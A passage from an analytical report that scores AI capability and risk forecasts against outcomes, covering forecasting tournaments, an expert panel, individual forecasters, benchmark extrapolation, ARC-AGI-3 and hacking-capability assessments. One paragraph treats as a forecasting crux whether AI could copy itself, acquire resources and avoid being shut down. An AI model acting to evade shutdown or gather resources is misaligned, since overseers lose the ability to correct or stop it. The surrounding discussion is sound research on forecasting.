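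Several prominent commentators changed their forecasts in the same month as the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, while many others remain sceptical. Those who changed their forecasts were largely responding to the same METR assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

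The November forecast should be easier to judge than the earlier ones because its date is only a year away. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its authors are calling for one. If companies or governments follow their advice, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

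## Panel and individual forecasts scored against outcomes

The dates set for some AI forecasts have already passed. The largest early set of these forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting short-term world events, and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage format encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

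By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and QuALITY is a set of questions about long passages of text.

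| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier penalty is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. The two groups' logarithmic penalties are 3.77 and 2.45, respectively. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score, so both groups did badly. The experts did better than the superforecasters only because they were less sure that it wouldn't happen.

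The two probabilities give a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3 in the experts' favour. For a reader who had trusted the two groups equally, this shifts the weights to about 79% for the experts' forecasts and 21% for the superforecasters'. On a question that is still open, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The new weights raise the combined forecast from 5% to about 7%.

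The four results aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied. Doing so would give 65 to 1, or 98% trust in the experts. Suppose instead that the superforecasters had given a 10% chance to rapid progress in language models, the experts had given 25%, and rapid progress guaranteed all four results. Together, the results would then favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1, or 71%. The truth is probably between these two estimates, but much nearer the lower one.

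Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to other subjects. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI did progress quickly.

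Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

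### Whether surprising progress should change estimates of catastrophe

The institute found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk, with correlations all close to zero for AI and for other dangers. So far, forecasters' short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe.

This doesn't settle whether the AI results themselves should matter. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a participant who foresaw the AI results but misjudged hydrogen gets a middling score. As a group, AI specialists were both less wrong about the tests and much more worried about extinction, but they differ from the comparison group in many other ways.

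*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project that examined the disagreement in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants came through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, so they don't represent AI experts in general. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

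The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

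The participants searched for cruxes, which are events by 2030 that would change their minds. To measure a crux, the researchers asked each person how likely the event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. In their report's example, a sceptic at 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The weighted average of the two is still 1%, as Bayes' rule requires. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

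Different expectations about progress in many AI capabilities explained little of the disagreement between the two groups. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If surprising test results made a sceptic certain of this, and nothing else changed, the sceptic's risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The groups disagreed mostly about what happens after such AI exists.

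Faster progress could matter more mainly through its effect on timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. A sceptic who came to expect several centuries' worth of progress within the next century should shift part of that 30% to earlier dates, unless they also expected society to adapt faster.

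Even so, closing the gap by moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose an Olympiad gold in 2025 is twice as likely in worlds headed for catastrophe, because progress is faster in them. The sceptic then moves from 0.12% to 0.24%, and a concerned person moves from 20% to 33%. Both have responded correctly to the same news, but they are now further apart in percentage points.

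### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected its AI forecasts only once, before ChatGPT was released. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Forecasts differed little between these professions but a lot between individuals. These individual differences accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

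One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, the median member of the public expected 50%, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The best score was 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

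The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem on the equations of fluid flow. The 60% forecast therefore gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the distant deadline makes it look better than it was. An expert who spread that 60% evenly over the period to 2040 would have given only a 4% or 5% chance of a solution by September 2026.

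Panellists revised their views upwards in the survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from people who took part in both this survey and the first, nine months earlier. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

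| Group | Mean expected level, mid-2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved most and nearly caught up with the experts, as one would hope from the group that had underestimated AI most in the tournament. The changes are modest, and 11% of participants moved down by more than a full level.

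The survey added a question about AGI, which it defined as commercially available AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of the 80%.

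The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

Those forecasts look like an extension of METR's original trend. Starting from an hour and a half in April, a doubling time of seven months gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December. METR had published the faster trend in January, and its 4.3-month doubling time gives nearly six hours. The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still, with an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so their two forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two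 years. Superforecasters said 2028, which fits better with their forecast for 2026.

### How wording changes the answers

The panel's own researchers misinterpreted one of its most quotable early results. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario close to what company leaders had predicted. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality, so the answers were forecasts of a vote share rather than probabilities. A panellist should answer 23% if they see a 23% chance of rapid progress and trust the panel to be unanimous and correct, but also if they are sure that progress won't be rapid and expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway.

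The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. Asking panellists to predict the panel's later vote was sensible, because such a prediction can be right or wrong, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. But many panellists probably answered the simpler question by mistake, and correcting the report can't reveal what they meant. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI, which may have led people to treat fast progress as normal.

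Later answers allow a rough check. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimates under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates that don't assume a particular pace of progress.

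| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | not given |

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall figures would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress from the first row and 25% from the second. Adding a middle scenario would lower both estimates, and medians don't necessarily combine this way. Still, the original 23% may have been close to what experts believed, even though the question hadn't asked for that.

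The table also bears on the earlier argument about capability surprises. These experts thought rapid progress would make catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 60% would therefore raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from about 4% to about 7%. That's a substantial change for someone who starts at 4%, but far too small to bring the estimates of the tournament's sceptics up to those of its pessimists.

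A survey's definition of catastrophe can affect its results more than its choice of respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for each of 18 of the 24 types of AI risk. The panel's figure for the same year was 0.3%. But the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, while the panel's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. The MIT figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise.

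When the panel used a lower threshold, its answers were much closer to MIT's. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event occurred, experts thought there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 15% by that year.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on small details. The panel gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The event didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

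### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third among 421 people in a survey that asked for forecasts about AI in 2025. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's forecast was higher because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

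Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though it might not be measurable. Cotra knew how uncertain METR's estimate was and relied more on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

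The March revision was very large relative to the uncertainty in the January forecast. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the January forecast gave about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule and starts at 1% has at most a 2% chance of reaching 50%. Either the January range was too narrow or the March revision went too far.

The later measurements support the second explanation. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original median. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about seven more months to reach 100 hours. Extrapolating back from November with METR's earlier doubling time of 4.3 months gives about six hours for February, half the figure that prompted the revision. But the November test included new and harder tasks, whereas Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the original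 suite. METR might find a longer horizon on the original kind of task if it could still measure one. The January forecast was about whatever figure METR reported, so it is easier to score, and it has done well so far.

In January, Cotra also listed ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five by December and a 20% chance for each of the other five. Those probabilities imply about five successes in total. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's assessment in mid-August, made with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It had probably done a third, making a passable visual novel. Its new mathematical proofs arguably met a fourth, though people doubted that AI could write the paper unaided. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

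Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of successes only weakly supports this, since two to four out of an expected five is about normal when 60% of the forecast period has passed. Mathematics was clearly ahead of schedule, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule.

Cotra didn't automatically raise the January estimates for extreme outcomes, which included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance of permanently losing control of AI. One reason was that Cotra had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. This is a good reason for caution, because success at them is weaker evidence that AI can do work that is hard to specify, such as running a research programme.

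### Whether almost everyone was too slow

In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, argued that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, AI experts somewhat closer, and company leaders only a little too optimistic. Besides the mathematics results, Todd cited the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

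The survey in which Cotra came third is a good test of this claim because it asked everyone the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
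| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters' predictions were nearly exact for two tests, too low for two and too high for one. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers and already expected rapid progress. Half of them predicted that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Todd's claim is therefore too broad. People who expected fast progress predicted test results well a year ahead, at least in 2025, while the expert panel's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was far behind actual progress within about a year.

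Revenue is stronger evidence for Todd, because even this group expected only about half of what companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that if forecasters had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, as the more optimistic ones did, they would still have forecast only $19 billion.

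Other forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and found that four had failed. These were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's schedule for AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The fifth, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a larger collection, also found that most of its predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred, by its authors' own grading.

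Both collections favour bold claims because people notice those, as *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges, so they can't show that the typical forecaster expected progress too soon. They do show that forecasts erred in both directions, and the type of claim seems to matter. Forecasts about tests with checkable answers were mostly about right or underestimated progress, while several of the failed predictions were about AI replacing people in whole jobs. Todd agrees that, as most forecasters had expected, large effects on employment and economic output hadn't appeared.

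Todd is also generous to company leaders. He suggests that anyone who had assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. Extending that rule to longer predictions gives a one-year forecast up to three years to come true. Musk's claim is therefore not yet refuted, but a rule that loose could make almost any optimistic forecast look nearly right.

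Many of the forecasts that were too low also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, which made many of his forecasts too low. Much of the expert panel may have made the same choice, in which case its errors on mathematics, coding and time horizons are largely one misjudgement about the pace of AI progress.

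Anthropic's prominent forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is among the fastest, and its deadline is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, using its own definition because Anthropic's was too vague to score.

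## Predicting benchmark scores from computing power and past results

Most of those forecasters relied on judgement. Other researchers fit equations to past test results and extrapolate from them, usually in two steps. They first predict a general measure of an AI model's ability from its release date or the computing power used to train it, then convert that measure into a score on a particular test.

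The general measure can be training loss, which is how badly an AI model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as computing power grows. It can also be a common factor, a single number that summarises results on many tests. This works because AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite a finding that one such factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores. Their two steps are

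z = ax + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(cz + d)))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of computing power, z is the general measure, and the other letters are constants fitted to past results. The second equation is an S-shaped curve because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. The curve is steepest in the middle, so an error in z changes the predicted score most there. The table shows the effect of an error that shifts cz + d by 0.5 in either direction.

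| Predicted score | Score if the shift is down | Score if the shift is up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 95% | 92% | 97% |

In one of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, a shift of 0.5 corresponds to about six months of progress. If the first step is six months off, a mid-range prediction of 54% should have been 42% or 66%. Dates are instead harder to predict for very high scores, because on the same curve going from 50% to 55% takes two to three months, while going from 90% to 95% takes about nine.

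### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the method on 38 AI models. They repeatedly fitted the equations to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. Each version's typical error for the best models of each period is listed below in percentage points. Elo is a rating based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through a common factor |
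|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts used the second-best version, based on release date and Elo, because companies no longer publish the computing power behind most leading AI models, and many of these models lack results on some of the tests. The backtest was also easier than the real task because some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts, published in February 2025, extended 11 months ahead.

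Two of the three tests have separate forecasts for AI models in a simple, fixed setup and for the best published setups. The outcomes are Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, and the human forecasts come from the survey in which Cotra placed third.

| Test | Equations, simple setup | Equations, best setup | Median human forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
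| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two tests, the equations' forecasts had nearly the same errors as the people's. On RE-Bench, the people's forecasts were almost exactly right and the equations' were far too low. Measured in time along the fitted curves, progress was about three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, six months ahead on Cybench and nearly a year and a half ahead on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because almost all their data came from AI models that improved through more training on text. Their RE-Bench forecast also relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into eliciting the models' best performance.

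Their 95% intervals for dates extended much further after the central estimate than before it, partly because the time to reach a score is the remaining gap divided by the rate of progress. If the central estimate is 12 months, halving the rate adds 12 months, while doubling it subtracts only six. They expected an AI model to match the RE-Bench expert baseline of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model did so by the end of 2025, which was within the interval, but the interval was almost eight years wide.

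The choice of setup mattered more than most errors in the fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore expected AI models to reach 90% in March 2026 with the best setups and in January 2028 with the simple one.

### Tests that don't follow the curve

The second step assumes that scores rise steadily with general ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) closely followed a simple curve relating training loss to score. On the others, scores fell as AI models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

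Some sudden jumps come from how answers are scored. If an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, an AI model that gets each step right 70% of the time scores about 3%, while one that does so 95% of the time scores about 60%. A forecaster who sees only the final scores would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Scoring the individual steps can reveal the gradual improvement, though Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps remain under every scoring method researchers have tried.

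Small changes to an experiment can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used and found clearly different trends on three. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, no trend appeared in one project, but only because its AI models were too similar in ability. Changing the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code also reversed which training data looked better for one task.

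The 39% figure describes individual tasks and shouldn't be applied to broad averages. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work that could predict the average score across a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. That makes the method better suited to forecasting general progress than to predicting when AI will acquire a specific dangerous skill.

### Gaps in the public record

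Few AI systems have the data needed to predict time horizons from computing power. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the available evidence. Of 62 prominent AI systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026, so none of the seven usable data points is from that year.

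The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, whose time-horizon measurements supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative observations (73%). A mistake in METR's tasks or timing would affect all 52, so agreement among them wouldn't rule out such a mistake. The 73% may overstate this dependence, because 52 is exactly two for each of the 26 systems, presumably the 50% and 80% horizons, which METR calculates from the same fitted curve. Counting one observation per system lowers METR's share to 58%. Costa also chose the systems for this analysis, so the percentages don't describe AI testing as a whole.

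Costa then compared the horizons of seven AI models on METR's original tasks with their horizons on Time Horizon 1.1, measuring both in doublings. A graph of new against old had a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would have been 1 if the new tasks had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage. At a slope of 1.21, if one AI model led another by two doublings on the old tasks, or four times the horizon, it would lead by 2.4 doublings on the new ones, or 5.3 times the horizon.

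A slope above 1 shortens the measured doubling time even if the AI models are the same. The slope of 1.21 accounts for most of the drop of about a fifth in doubling time that followed METR's switch of tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain because a sample of seven AI models can reliably reveal only a slope that differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

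A slope also depends on the units. Costa compared six AI models on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentages, 1.98 in logarithms of the scores and 0.98 in log-odds, the scale that the S-shaped curve uses. Only the last figure suggests a simple shift, although all three describe the same results.

### Scores without equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI capability, because none has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. But someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four, even if they are probably better.

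On METR's chart, for example, the measured horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that this increase, in hours, is larger than all the progress before it. In doublings, it is smaller than the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (1.3 compared with 2.4). The data don't show which unit matches what people mean by capability.

Combining many tests doesn't solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same S-shaped curve to every test, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference overall. The more serious problem is that people design new tests to separate the AI models available at the time. If newer tests each cover a narrower range of ability, a small improvement raises scores a lot. The index can distinguish this from real acceleration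 only by assuming that every test has the same shape of curve.

Rankings mostly hold up against the argument, because a higher score is still evidence of greater ability. Some comparisons of dates hold up too. If one company's AI model matches in September what another's could do in April, the gap is five months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Claims about rates are less secure. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 compares two slopes on such an index, so the ratio describes how the index changed and may not describe how capability did.

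Forecasting is less vulnerable than Lewis's argument might suggest, because a forecaster needs only a scale on which progress has been regular, whatever its units mean, and anyone can check a predicted score against the outcome. Pimpale and colleagues found that the Elo ratings of the best AI models had risen almost in a straight line with release date. Such a trend may end, however, and forecasts based on it could then be wrong.

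### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched by the ARC Prize foundation in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. An AI model scores 100% if it finishes every level with no more actions than the human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The table gives scores on the foundation's standard setup, along with their log-odds.

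| 2026 | AI model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 0.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.3 |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the launch figure, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the June figure. The jump to 30.2% is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The November scores are from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

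Progress between June and September was about 60 times as large as between March and June in percentage points, but only about four times as large in log-odds. The S-shaped curve therefore removes much of the apparent acceleration, but it wouldn't have produced a good forecast, because two scores near zero are a poor basis for estimating the rate of progress. Extending the log-odds trend from March and June gives about 7% for September, when the actual score was 62.7%.

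The scoring rule makes low scores even lower. Commenters in *ARC-AGI-3*, a forum thread started by lairv, noted that the rule squares an AI model's efficiency, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a human to finish a level gets 1% for it. The squaring probably explains little of the later rise in scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* observes that once leading AI models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. Six months after launch, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though not in the standard setup.

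The setup greatly affects the scores. After each move, the standard setup discards the AI model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes it saved. It also drops the oldest moves when the record gets too long. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with and without these changes. Its best score was 62.7% without them and 99.9% with them. With the changes, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

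Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that it did too, and explains that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and a change of setup can't account for it.

But the low scores in spring were a poor guide to what AI models could do with better software around them. Zeng and colleagues had AI models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. By July, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 99% on the public games, with Claude Fable 5 replaying those it did badly on. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the standard setup. The two figures come from different games, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the others. A forecast extrapolated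 from the standard scores was therefore partly a forecast of how soon AI models would learn to cope with losing their memory.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

A second apparent break came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a way to use a known flaw in an attack.

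To assess how well AI models carry out cyber exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into an index and drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests such as Cybench. Newer, harder tests showed the gap. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute likewise found continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

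The seven-month figure assumes the index will continue in a straight line, so Lewis's objection applies to it. Later results allow a rough check that doesn't need equal units. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos Preview had made a big jump. So another company had at least matched Mythos Preview on that test within five months, which is inside Epoch AI's interval.

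Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on what the trend is based on. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it didn't, given its larger size and the time that had passed. On that view, a forecast based on release dates would miss the jump, while one based on computing power might have predicted it. Costa found that none of the closed 2026 systems in the audit has a public estimate of training compute, so outsiders can't test this.

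The evidence about finding flaws is much weaker. AI models had already saturated every test of this skill in source code that Epoch AI knew of, so it counted the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its AI models for the search, and other companies were spending more too. If organisations searched three or four times as hard, older AI models might have produced much of the same rise.

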